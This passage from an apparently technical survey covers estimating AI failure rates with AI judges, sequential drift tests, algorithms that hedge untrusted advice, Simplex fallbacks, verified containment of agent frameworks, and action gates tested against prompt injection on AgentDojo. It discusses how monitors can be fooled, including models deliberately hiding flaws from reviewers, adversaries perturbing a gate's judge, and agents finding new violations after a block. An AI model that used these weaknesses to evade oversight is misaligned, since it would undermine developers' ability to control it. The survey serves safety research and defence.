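The table shows how much a judge helps if it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes. The variances are relative to using human labels alone.

| Failure rate | Agreement with humans | Correlation | Variance with PPI | Variance with targeted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.0% | 0.79 | 37% | 29% |
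| 1% | 98.8% | 0.59 | 65% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.24 | 94% | 29% |

As failures become rarer, agreement rises but PPI helps less, because false alarms make up most of the judge's flags. In the last column, the developer uses the judge to decide which cases people should check. One-sixth of the human labels go to random flagged cases and the rest to random unflagged ones. The developer estimates the failure rate in each group and weights it by the group's size. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply here because it assumes uniform sampling.

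Targeting also keeps the estimate unbiased even if the judge is bad, because the developer knows each case's chance of being labeled. If the judge's flags were random, the variance would be only about 10–18% higher than with uniform sampling. The developer still has to label some unflagged cases, because they contain every failure the judge missed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, only about one unflagged case in 5,000 is a failure, so a good estimate still requires thousands of labels.

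### Tests that allow constant checking

If a developer repeats an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate after every case, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a common version of this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data in which nothing had changed.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It therefore reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at whatever point the developer stops, even if they choose that point after seeing the data. For an e-process *E* that starts at 1, Ville's inequality states that

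P(*Eₜ* ≥ *c* at any time *t*) ≤ 1/*c*.

The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or unfavorable to the gambler, who therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system's failure rate has risen above 1%, and bets that it is 3%. The evidence starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, these factors average exactly 1. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20, so three failures in the first 17 cases would trigger it.

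If the true failure rate is 3%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.0132 per case on average. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so a simple estimate of the average wait is 230 cases. The actual average is closer to 260 because the last failure usually pushes the evidence past 20. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average is about 40 cases.

A fixed-size test could instead check 262 cases and raise the alarm if at least six failed. It also has a 5% false alarm rate, and it detects a 3% failure rate 80% of the time. After 262 cases, the e-process has raised the alarm in only half to two-thirds of runs, which is the tradeoff for being able to stop at any time. However, it keeps collecting evidence and is certain to detect a constant 3% rate eventually. The fixed-size test needs about 520 cases to detect that rate 95% of the time, and it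 can't stop early when the failure rate is 10%.

The e-process also doesn't require exchangeability. It is valid as long as the chance of failure, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 1%. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the models.

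### Choosing the bet

The choice of 3% affects how quickly the alarm sounds, but not the test's validity. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm takes about 1,700 cases on average. If the true rate is below about 1.8%, the evidence tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. The developer can split the initial dollar evenly between 2% and 3%, which shortens the average wait at a true rate of 2% to about 1,000 cases and lengthens it at 3% by at most about 50 cases.

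A long healthy period also slows detection. After 1,000 cases at a 1% failure rate, the evidence has typically fallen to about one ten-thousandth. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the alarm takes roughly another 930 cases to go off. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulated this kind of problem with a more flexible mixture of bets. In each run, the failure rate rose from 2% after 1,000 cases, and the run ended 1,000 cases later. When the rate rose to 20%, the alarm went off in every run, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the alarm went off in only 45% of runs, with an average delay of 490 cases.

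The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure reduces this delay by adding up the evidence from every possible starting point, so that old successes don't offset the evidence of a recent change. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one.

### Ignoring harmless changes

A test that detects any change in the data will also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with weighted-conformal martingales. A martingale here is an e-process whose expected next value equals its current value if the hypothesis is true.

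As in conformal prediction, the method ranks each new case against past cases by how poorly it fits, here expressing the rank as a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the cases are exchangeable, *p* should be spread evenly over that range. The test is a bet that *p* will be mostly high or mostly low. For example, a bet on low values multiplies the evidence against exchangeability by 1.5 − *p*, so a case with *p* = 0.1 raises it by 40%.

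WATCH reweights past cases to correct for covariate shift, as weighted conformal prediction does, and raises an alarm if new cases still look unusual. A second test checks only the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main test does, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

When that relationship changed, WATCH detected the change more than three times as fast as a betting-based test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). Both methods had a false alarm limit of 1%. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm, over 200 runs.

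| Dataset | WATCH | Same test without reweighting | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Reweighting had almost no effect on detection speed, and it protected against needless alarms. When the inputs in the medical data changed in a way that didn't reduce coverage, the unweighted test raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

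These were small prediction models, and WATCH needs a correct label for every case it tests. The theory also requires that a new case not depend on the order of past cases, once we know which cases they were. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and gave a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds in the setting they tested, but it may well fail in a long conversation, where the order of messages matters.

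### Combining the two hedges

If people check one case in 20, an alarm raised after 260 checked cases comes after about 5,200 cases in total. At a failure rate of 3%, about 156 of those have failed. An AI judge can shorten this delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses PPI to estimate the failure rate at each step and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the rate's running average exceeds a limit. The bound stays valid under constant checking, as long as λ depends only on earlier data.

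They tested this on a small model answering questions, with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone and at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which shortened the delay by about a third. With the weakest judge, it came at step 509, or at step 528 when λ was fixed at 1. By default, their tests allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delays.

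The judge may also change, because a provider can update the model behind it without notice. A fall in scores could then come from a worse product or a stricter judge. To tell these apart, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled cases, called anchors. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so an e-process on the gap between the judge's and human labels detects only changes in the judge. If this e-process raises an alarm before the main alarm or soon after it, the system attributes the problem to the judge.

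When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the system correctly identified the change in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter judging prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries. The system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every case, or 21% in a less sensitive setting. But anchors can only reveal changes that affect cases like them, so anchors made of old chat questions might not show that a new judge behaves differently on new coding tasks.

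### What the human sample can miss

The human-labelled cases must be a random sample, or the developer must know each case's chance of selection. User complaints don't qualify, because people complain only about failures they notice. The labels must also stay current, because a correction based on January's cases may be wrong in March if the tasks have changed, even with the same judge.

A random audit can still miss a problem in a small group. In another simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution*, 1% of cases came from a group with a 15% failure rate, while the overall rate was 2.1%. The system passed every audit of 1,600 random cases. A separate guarantee for the group required 312 of its cases, which would take about 31,200 random cases to collect. Li found the same effect in monitoring, where a single test for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate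 tests for each topic did.

### When people cannot judge the output

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers miss half of all failures, PPI will converge on half the true rate, and more judge labels will only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. In the test of 1% against 3%, a true rate of 3% would look like 1.5%, and the test would probably never raise an alarm. If the judge misses the same failures as the reviewers, its labels will correlate highly with theirs, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

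If experts can still recognize failures, the developer can treat ordinary reviewers as another biased judge and correct their verdicts with a small random sample of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to people, so reviewers who are less accurate than the model can save at most half of the expert labels.

The developer can also plant known flaws to measure what fraction of them reviewers miss. If reviewers report a 2% failure rate, find 70% of planted flaws and never flag a good answer, the corrected rate is 2%/0.7, or about 2.9%. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful if a model is deliberately hiding the real ones.

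Some tasks can be checked reliably even if people can't follow the work. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, for example, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. But success on these tasks is weak evidence about tasks without such a check. Double robustness doesn't help with those tasks, because they have no chance of getting a correct label, so any estimate for them depends entirely on the judge.

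A developer who doesn't trust the AI judge can only give a range for the failure rate. Suppose people can't reliably evaluate 20% of a system's tasks, and the other 80% have a failure rate of 1%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, and labelling more of the easy tasks won't narrow the range. To narrow it, the developer needs either an assumption about the judge or a way to make the hard tasks easier for people to evaluate, which is the purpose of debate.

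## Using untrusted advice with a cap on the damage

Audits estimate how good a model's past output was, but a developer often has to act on a prediction before anyone can check it. Algorithms with predictions, also known as learning-augmented algorithms, are designed for this situation. The strong assumption is that the advice is right, while the weak assumption covers only the problem itself, such as the loss from each action, and allows the advice to be arbitrarily wrong.

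Researchers usually measure performance by the cost ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field, define three properties:

- Consistency is the highest cost ratio when the advice is exactly right.
- Robustness is the highest cost ratio with any advice at all.
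- Smoothness is a bound on the cost ratio that rises with the size of the error.

A smoothness bound alone doesn't cap the damage, because it may keep rising without limit as the error grows.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *B* = 100, without knowing how long the season will last. In hindsight, the lowest cost is the number of skiing days or 100, whichever is smaller. With no forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which costs at most 199, about twice the minimum.

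Suppose the skier gets a forecast of the number of days. The trusting rule is to buy on the first day if the forecast is at least 100, and otherwise to rent throughout. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 100 times the minimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) fixed this with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day λ*B* if the forecast is at least *B*, and on day *B*/λ otherwise. With λ = 1/2, these are days 50 and 200.

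- If the forecast is long and right, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 instead of 100. The ratio is 1.49.
- If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 50, the skier has paid 149 instead of 50. The ratio is 2.98.
- If the forecast is short and right, the skier only rents, which is optimal.
- If the forecast is short but the season lasts at least 200 days, the skier pays 199 + 100 = 299 instead of 100. The ratio is 2.99.

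The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the minimum with exact advice and at most 3 times with any advice. For general λ, buying on day λ*B* costs about (1 + λ)*B*. Dividing by *B* gives a consistency of 1 + λ, and dividing by λ*B*, for a season that ends that day, gives a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. The late purchase on day *B*/λ has the same cap. Kumar and colleagues also prove a smoothness bound of

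1 + λ + error ÷ [(1 − λ) × minimum cost],

where the error is the difference in days between the forecast and the season.

If a forecast of a long season is right, the premium is 49. If the season ends after 10 days, the hedge saves 90 compared with buying at once, so it saves money on average only if the chance of such a failure is above about 35%. If the forecast is for a short season, the premium is zero, and the hedge saves 9,701 if the season lasts 10,000 days.

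### Why some premium is unavoidable

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof that no fixed purchase day does better on both measures for every forecast. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 days, and the skier wants to pay at most 150 if it is right. They must then buy by day 51. But the season could end on the day they buy, and until then it looks the same as a long one. A skier who buys on day 51 would then have paid 150 for a season that would have cost 51 to rent, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier raises this ratio. As *B* grows, the lowest achievable ratio approaches 3, or 1 + 1/λ in general.

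Choosing the purchase day at random improves the trade-off, because nobody can time the end of the season to match it. Wei and Zhang prove that a randomized rule whose expected cost ratio is capped at γ must have a consistency of at least γ log(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule essentially achieves this bound when *B* is large.

| Cap with any advice | Exact advice, fixed day | Exact advice, random day |
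|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

These are limits for the worst forecast, and a skier can often do better with the forecast they actually have. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that the standard rule is not optimal for every forecast. For example, if the forecast is 120 days, the skier can plan to buy on day 121. They then pay 1.2 times the minimum if the forecast is right and at most 2.2 times if it is wrong, compared with 1.49 and 2.98 under the standard rule. But if the season lasts just one day longer than forecast, they pay 2.2 times the minimum instead of 1.2, while the standard rule stays at 1.49. The paper therefore also presents rules that tolerate small errors.

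Whether untrusted advice needs a hedge depends on how much damage following it fully can do. Suppose a computer has two jobs of unknown length, can switch between them, and should minimize the sum of their finishing times. If it trusts the forecast lengths and runs the job with the shorter forecast first, the sum is minimal when the forecasts are right and at most twice the minimum when they are wrong, without any hedge. With *n* jobs, the bound for full trust rises to *n* times the minimum.

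### Mixing two methods

A simpler hedge is to toss a coin to choose between the trusting rule and the plan that ignores the forecast. If the forecast is for a long season and is right, the skier's expected cost is (100 + 199)/2 = 149.5, almost the same as under the rule with λ = 1/2. But if the forecast is 50 days and the season lasts 10,000, the expected cost is about 5,100, compared with 299 under the λ = 1/2 rule.

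Even with only a 1% chance of trusting the forecast, the trusting branch alone would add 10,000 to the expected cost in a season of a million days. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a mixture has no cap if one of its branches has none. The rule with λ instead changes the decision itself, so that the skier eventually buys even after a short forecast.

Blending two decisions can fail in the same way. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who must buy a fixed amount of electricity over *T* periods and also pays a charge for the largest single purchase. Suppose *T* is 1,000 and the price is always zero, so only the peak charge matters. The best plan is to buy the same amount in every period. If the advice is to buy everything in one period, a customer who always buys the average of the advised amount and a safe amount will buy at least half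 the total in that period, which is 500 times the minimum peak.

Bibbens and colleagues instead follow the advice only while the accumulated cost of doing so stays within a budget. Bad advice then adds a limited amount to the cost, rather than a fixed share of the damage it would do. This achieves the best possible trade-off up to constant factors. Algorithms that used advice came within about 20% of the minimum cost on average in tests on prices from four US grid regions, with day-ahead prices as the advice.

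### Learning without knowing whether the data are random

When a decision repeats many times, the developer can learn which option is best. In a multi-armed bandit problem, they choose one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds and see only that option's result. Regret is the total loss minus the loss from always using the best single option.

The usual strong assumption is that each option's losses are random with a fixed average. Good methods then have regret of order log *T* times the sum of 1/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the gap between option *i* and the best one. Under the weak assumption, an adversary can choose the losses, and the best achievable regret is of order √(*KT*). *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) describes a best-of-both-worlds guarantee as logarithmic regret on random data and √*T* regret on adversarial data, achieved without prior knowledge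 of which kind of data it is.

One early approach assumed random data, tested that assumption continually, and switched permanently to a defensive method if it failed. Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, introduced, needs no such test. In round *t*, it chooses option *i* with probability

4 ÷ [η(*Lᵢ* − *x*)]²,

where *Lᵢ* is the option's estimated total loss so far, η is 2/√*t*, and *x* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To keep the estimates right on average, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that option. Options that look bad become rare, but their probability never reaches zero, so the method can still notice if they improve.

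With *K* options, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 4√(*KT*) + 1 on any data. On random data with a single best option, it is at most the sum of (4 log *T* + 12)/Δᵢ over the other options, plus smaller terms, where Δᵢ is the gap in expected loss between option *i* and the best option. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first bound is about 5,700 and the second is about 750.

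A refined version has a leading term within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum on random data with average losses near one half. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations, it did slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular method for random data. In one of their adversarial environments, Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, meaning it kept losing at nearly the same rate, while Tsallis-INF's regret grew only logarithmically.

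These guarantees concern average performance. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof that no method can combine optimal regret on random data with the optimal high-probability guarantee against an adversary. Low regret is also weak evidence of safety if every option is harmful, because it only means that the method did nearly as well as the least harmful one.

### Staying close to a baseline

A developer who already has an acceptable system may care more about not falling below its performance than about finding the best option quickly. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the total reward to stay at all times above a share 1 − α of what the existing system would have earned.

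Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%. Each round with the baseline adds 0.05 to a budget. Trying an option that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so the developer can initially afford one such trial after nine baseline rounds. Conservative UCB, the method of Wu and colleagues, tries a new option only if a cautious estimate of the budget would stay above zero. The constraint then holds with high probability at all times. The regret on random data is of order

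√(*KTL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and *L* grows logarithmically with *T*. The first term is the regret of the ordinary method, and the second is the premium, which becomes relatively small as *T* grows. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a premium of order *K*/(αμ₀) in the worst case. Their method for adversarial rewards has a premium of order *KL*²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether this can be improved.

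The constraint still allows substantial losses. If the baseline earns 500,000 over a million rounds, 10% of its reward is 50,000. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a method whose expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most 1 over all *T* rounds, even against an adversary. Its regret relative to the best option is of order √*T*/δ, up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the smallest probability with which the baseline chooses any option.

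The method mostly follows the baseline and gives a small weight to a learning algorithm. In a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors with random play as the baseline, the learner initially controls about one round in 4,400. When the baseline's estimated losses become clearly too high, the method doubles the learner's weight. By then, the learner's estimated gain over the baseline is enough to cover what it might lose at the higher weight.

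This guarantee requires the baseline to try every option sometimes. A baseline that always does the same thing provides no information about the alternatives, and Müller and colleagues cite a proof that no method can both have constant regret relative to such a baseline and learn the best option. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a cautious baseline would never take some actions. The developer can restrict the method to the actions the baseline takes, but then the method can't discover that an excluded action is better.

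*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a method that combines baseline protection with both best-of-both-worlds guarantees, without needing to know *T* in advance. If δ is 0.1 and each round's loss is at most 1, the bound on expected excess loss over the baseline is 56 after a million rounds, which is meaningful protection. But the bounds on regret to the best option include the cube of a logarithmic factor. That factor is 28 here, so its cube is about 22,000. Unless the unspecified constant is tiny, these bounds exceed a million, the most that any method could lose, so they are informative only for much longer runs. Some extra factor is unavoidable, because an earlier result rules out combining logarithmic regret to the baseline with a worst-case regret of exactly order √*T*.

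### Advice from language models

Some of these guarantees apply directly when the advice comes from a language model. A company deciding whether to rent cloud servers or reserve them for a year faces a version of the ski problem. If a language model forecasts how many days the company will need the servers, and the company follows the rule with λ = 1/2, it will pay at most three times the minimum cost. The proof covers every possible forecast, so this cap holds even if the forecast is deliberately misleading, provided that the model's output affects only when the company reserves the servers.

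Zhao and colleagues warn that a language model's free-form output, such as text, code or plans, brings no guarantee of consistency or robustness without a new model of the problem and a new proof. The developer first needs a way to convert the output into something the algorithm can use, and a definition of its error. The closest example in their survey is a result about data streams, which assumes that an oracle can identify the most frequent items. Experiments used ChatGPT and Gemini as the oracle but did not prove that either model meets this assumption on every stream.

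Setting λ according to the model's stated confidence would also need a proof, because confidence may not predict correctness. Guarantees for separate components don't simply multiply either. If one model's output determines the next model's task, the second model may solve the wrong task perfectly.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies baseline constraints when the feedback is comparisons, as in preference training. It finds that directly applying a method for numerical rewards can lead to linear regret, and it develops methods that satisfy the constraint with high probability at all times.

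The largest obstacle is the damage a single action can do. The skier knows that one more day of renting costs 1, and the bandit methods assume that the loss in each round is bounded. An AI agent that can delete a database or publish confidential files might do more damage in one step than any cap allows. For a cap to protect anything, the developer has to either limit what one action can do or hand control to a fallback (a simpler, trusted component) before the agent takes such an action.

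## Fallbacks and enforced limits for AI agents that may be misaligned

Control engineers' standard way to use a controller they don't trust is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by Lui Sha. A high-performance controller runs the system, a simpler trusted controller serves as the fallback, and a decision module switches between them. The system stays safe even if the high-performance controller is arbitrarily bad or hostile, as long as the fallback, the decision module, the sensors and the engineers' model of the system are right. This is a weaker assumption than that the high-performance controller works correctly.

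### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the decision module checks the road ten times a second. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 41 metres away, braking now will stop the car in time. But if the main controller accelerates for another tenth of a second, the car will be 39 metres from the obstacle and need about 41 metres to stop. The decision module therefore has to check whether the fallback could still stop the car in time after one more step by the main controller.

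Let *R* be a set of safe states in which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in *R*. The decision module lets the main controller act only if the next state will also be in *R*, and otherwise uses the fallback. If the system starts in *R*, it never leaves. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result without making any assumption about the main controller.

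Engineers can rarely calculate the largest possible *R*. An estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the decision module switch needlessly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses an index that is 0 when a pendulum is balanced upright and 1 at the edge of the estimated set. The fallback takes over at 1 and gives control back only at 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. Because computing time was short, the monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one. This relies on the estimated set being much smaller than the true one, so the strict proof doesn't cover this setup, although the pendulum never failed for this reason in the paper's tests.

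### What robots lose

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied the design to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the fallback about 1.2 million times from different starting states. The robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path when it started in a state they accepted as recoverable. The robot can move 0.05 metres between checks, so they tightened the switching boundary by that amount. After a switch, the fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to settle in the simulations.

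| Controller | Curved track: speed / largest deviation | Sharp turns: speed / largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.544 m/s / 0.23 m | 0.730 m/s / 1.38 m |
| Simplex | 0.543 m/s / 0.19 m | 0.492 m/s / 0.71 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.498 m/s / 0.20 m | 0.490 m/s / 0.54 m |
| Conventional alternative | 0.995 m/s / 0.34 m | 0.949 m/s / 0.73 m |

On the curved track, where the learned controller is safe, Simplex is 0.2% slower than the learned controller. On the track with sharp turns, Simplex keeps the robot within the limit but is a third slower than the learned controller and hardly faster than the fallback alone. The fallback covers up to 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the straight stretches are only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the learned controller rarely controls the robot. A conventional controller is nearly twice as fast as Simplex on both tracks and also stays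 within 1 metre, so a developer should check whether the untrusted component is needed.

The deviation of 0.71 metres is also larger than the simulated 0.681 metres, because the simulations didn't include such sharp turns. With a deliberately undertrained controller, Simplex reduced the largest deviation from 2.75 to 0.94 metres. The robot met its safety requirement both times, but under conditions that the analysis hadn't covered.

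*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design that uses several fallbacks and fits the recoverable set to current conditions, so the main controller can stay in charge more often. The decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the time between control actions.

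Needless stops can be a far bigger drawback than added computation. Bansal and colleagues simulated a self-driving car whose learned obstacle detector failed. They tested it with and without an older design, Perception Simplex, which checks for missed obstacles with a simpler laser-based detector and brakes to a stop when it finds one. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed in all 10 runs, while the protected car never crashed but never finished its route. With an obstacle in the next lane, the unprotected car finished all 10 runs and the protected car finished one.

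Bansal and colleagues let the trusted layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, so that an obstacle in the next lane only makes it ease off the throttle. With this change, the car finished 7 of 10 runs, still without a crash. The new design also assumes that the lane estimate is right. They argue that a car needs correct lane estimates anyway, but the new design is riskier than the older one when the lane and obstacle estimates both fail. If both fail and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to each component that uses the faulty output, the chance of a planning failure is 75% without protection, 50% with the older design and 62.5% with the new one. In their test, both estimates came from the same neural network, so a joint failure is plausible.

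The trusted layer can also report the obstacle to the planner and check a revised plan before it resorts to braking. In another simulator, this let the car finish 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane.

All of these designs require that the untrusted part can't tamper with the trusted part. Nesti and colleagues ran both parts on one computer under a hypervisor, a small program that keeps virtual machines separate, and gave only the trusted part access to the motors. In a normal run, their rover's speed limits never took effect. When they doubled the neural network's speed commands to simulate an attack, the trusted part slowed the rover near walls and it finished the course. The isolation took considerable engineering because they had to divide sensors, ports and processor cores between the two parts. On the pendulum, the full control loop took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds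 available.

### Limits that hold for any agent

A software agent acts through its agentic framework, much as a robot acts through its motors. The framework is the ordinary program that turns a language model's output into file reads, tool calls and other actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves limits on this program instead of on the model, so it doesn't need the strong assumption that the model is aligned.

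One approach uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represents the model as a function that may return any action of a permitted type. The first proof shows that a simplified system obeys the safety policy whatever actions the model chooses. The second shows that every step of the detailed system matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. Any sequence of actions in the detailed system therefore has a matching safe sequence, so all its effects obey the policy. This guarantee holds whatever the model's abilities or aims.

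Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps, and any forbidden request has no effect.

The guarantee depends on these weaker assumptions:

- Every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the checked interface. Bugs in the operating system or the hardware could break this assumption.
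- The policy prohibits what the developer wants to prohibit. If it allows email to any address, it also allows the agent to email a confidential file.
- The proof checker, the compiler and a small amount of connecting code are correct.

How much usefulness the agent loses depends mostly on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney write that "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it", which applies equally to useful actions. A general command shell would restore much of the lost usefulness, but the guarantee would then mean little, because nearly any effect could pass as a single approved action. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. They did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do.

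The proofs took fairly little compute. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But a proof can succeed for the wrong reason. In one setting, the model that wrote the specification left a field empty, which made a safety condition about the field's contents automatically true. The specification passed all three quality checks even though it didn't monitor the effect it was supposed to restrict.

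### What a gate can enforce

A gate is a program that allows or blocks each action before it happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies which rules a gate can enforce without ever blocking an agent that complies. Suppose an assistant may send each recipient at most $1,000 a day, and must send nothing after the user withdraws permission. The gate can enforce both rules by tracking each recipient's daily total and whether the user has withdrawn permission.

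Ray proves that a gate with reliable access to the facts it needs can enforce exactly the rules that meet two conditions. Every violation must occur at a definite point and be impossible to repair afterward, and the gate must be able to recognize that point from the history so far. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment risks a violation that the gate can't undo, while blocking it may stop a compliant agent. The developer could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no new payment until the agent has confirmed the last one.

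A developer may also want to know whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a mistake might make the rules useless. Ray proves that no program can always determine this if the rules use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A program can always determine it for a more limited class of rules that includes spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

Applying many important rules takes judgement, for example to decide whether an email contains personal information. The gate must then rely on a judge that can make mistakes. For a single decision, the available information limits how low the miss rate can be at a given false alarm rate, however the judge processes that information.

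Conformal calibration can still limit the misses, but limiting them over a whole task takes many examples. If a task has 20 actions and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of a violation, the simplest method divides the 5% by 20, which allows a miss rate of 0.25% per action. Certifying that rate requires at least 399 examples of harmful actions. With fewer, the only threshold that can be certified is one that blocks every action. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by 20, but then each example has to be a whole task.

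Ray tested 23 judges on 35 harmful and 97 harmless instructions. With a 5% limit on misses, all 23 blocked everything because there were too few harmful examples for calibration. This limit requires 19, and Ray calibrated on half the data at a time, which left 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, a gate using the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

An opponent who can change the judge's input weakens these certificates. If the changes raise the judge's miss rate by 2 percentage points, the bound on the risk over 20 actions rises by 40 percentage points.

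### The effect of blocking on an agent's work

Ray also ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools whose output may contain malicious instructions. The lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge, and the stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge. Each column covers 949 episodes.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
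| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevents 4.3 attacks and loses 7.4 completed tasks per 100 episodes. It is worthwhile if an attack does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a completed task does good. If attacks were 100 times rarer in real use and the gate lost just as many tasks, that threshold would be about 170. The lighter gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

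The stricter gate seems to protect mainly by blocking so much. In a separate test with pairs of identical actions, one requested by the user and the other prompted by untrusted text, a 3-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorized action as riskier only 56% of the time, compared with 97% for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. A developer therefore can't predict a gate's effect from recordings of an agent without one. Two agents may behave identically until the first block, after which one stops and the other attempts a new violation.

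In these tests, the harmful instructions came from outsiders. An agent with harmful aims of its own might respond differently to a gate, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the risk it poses.

### AI control as a hedge

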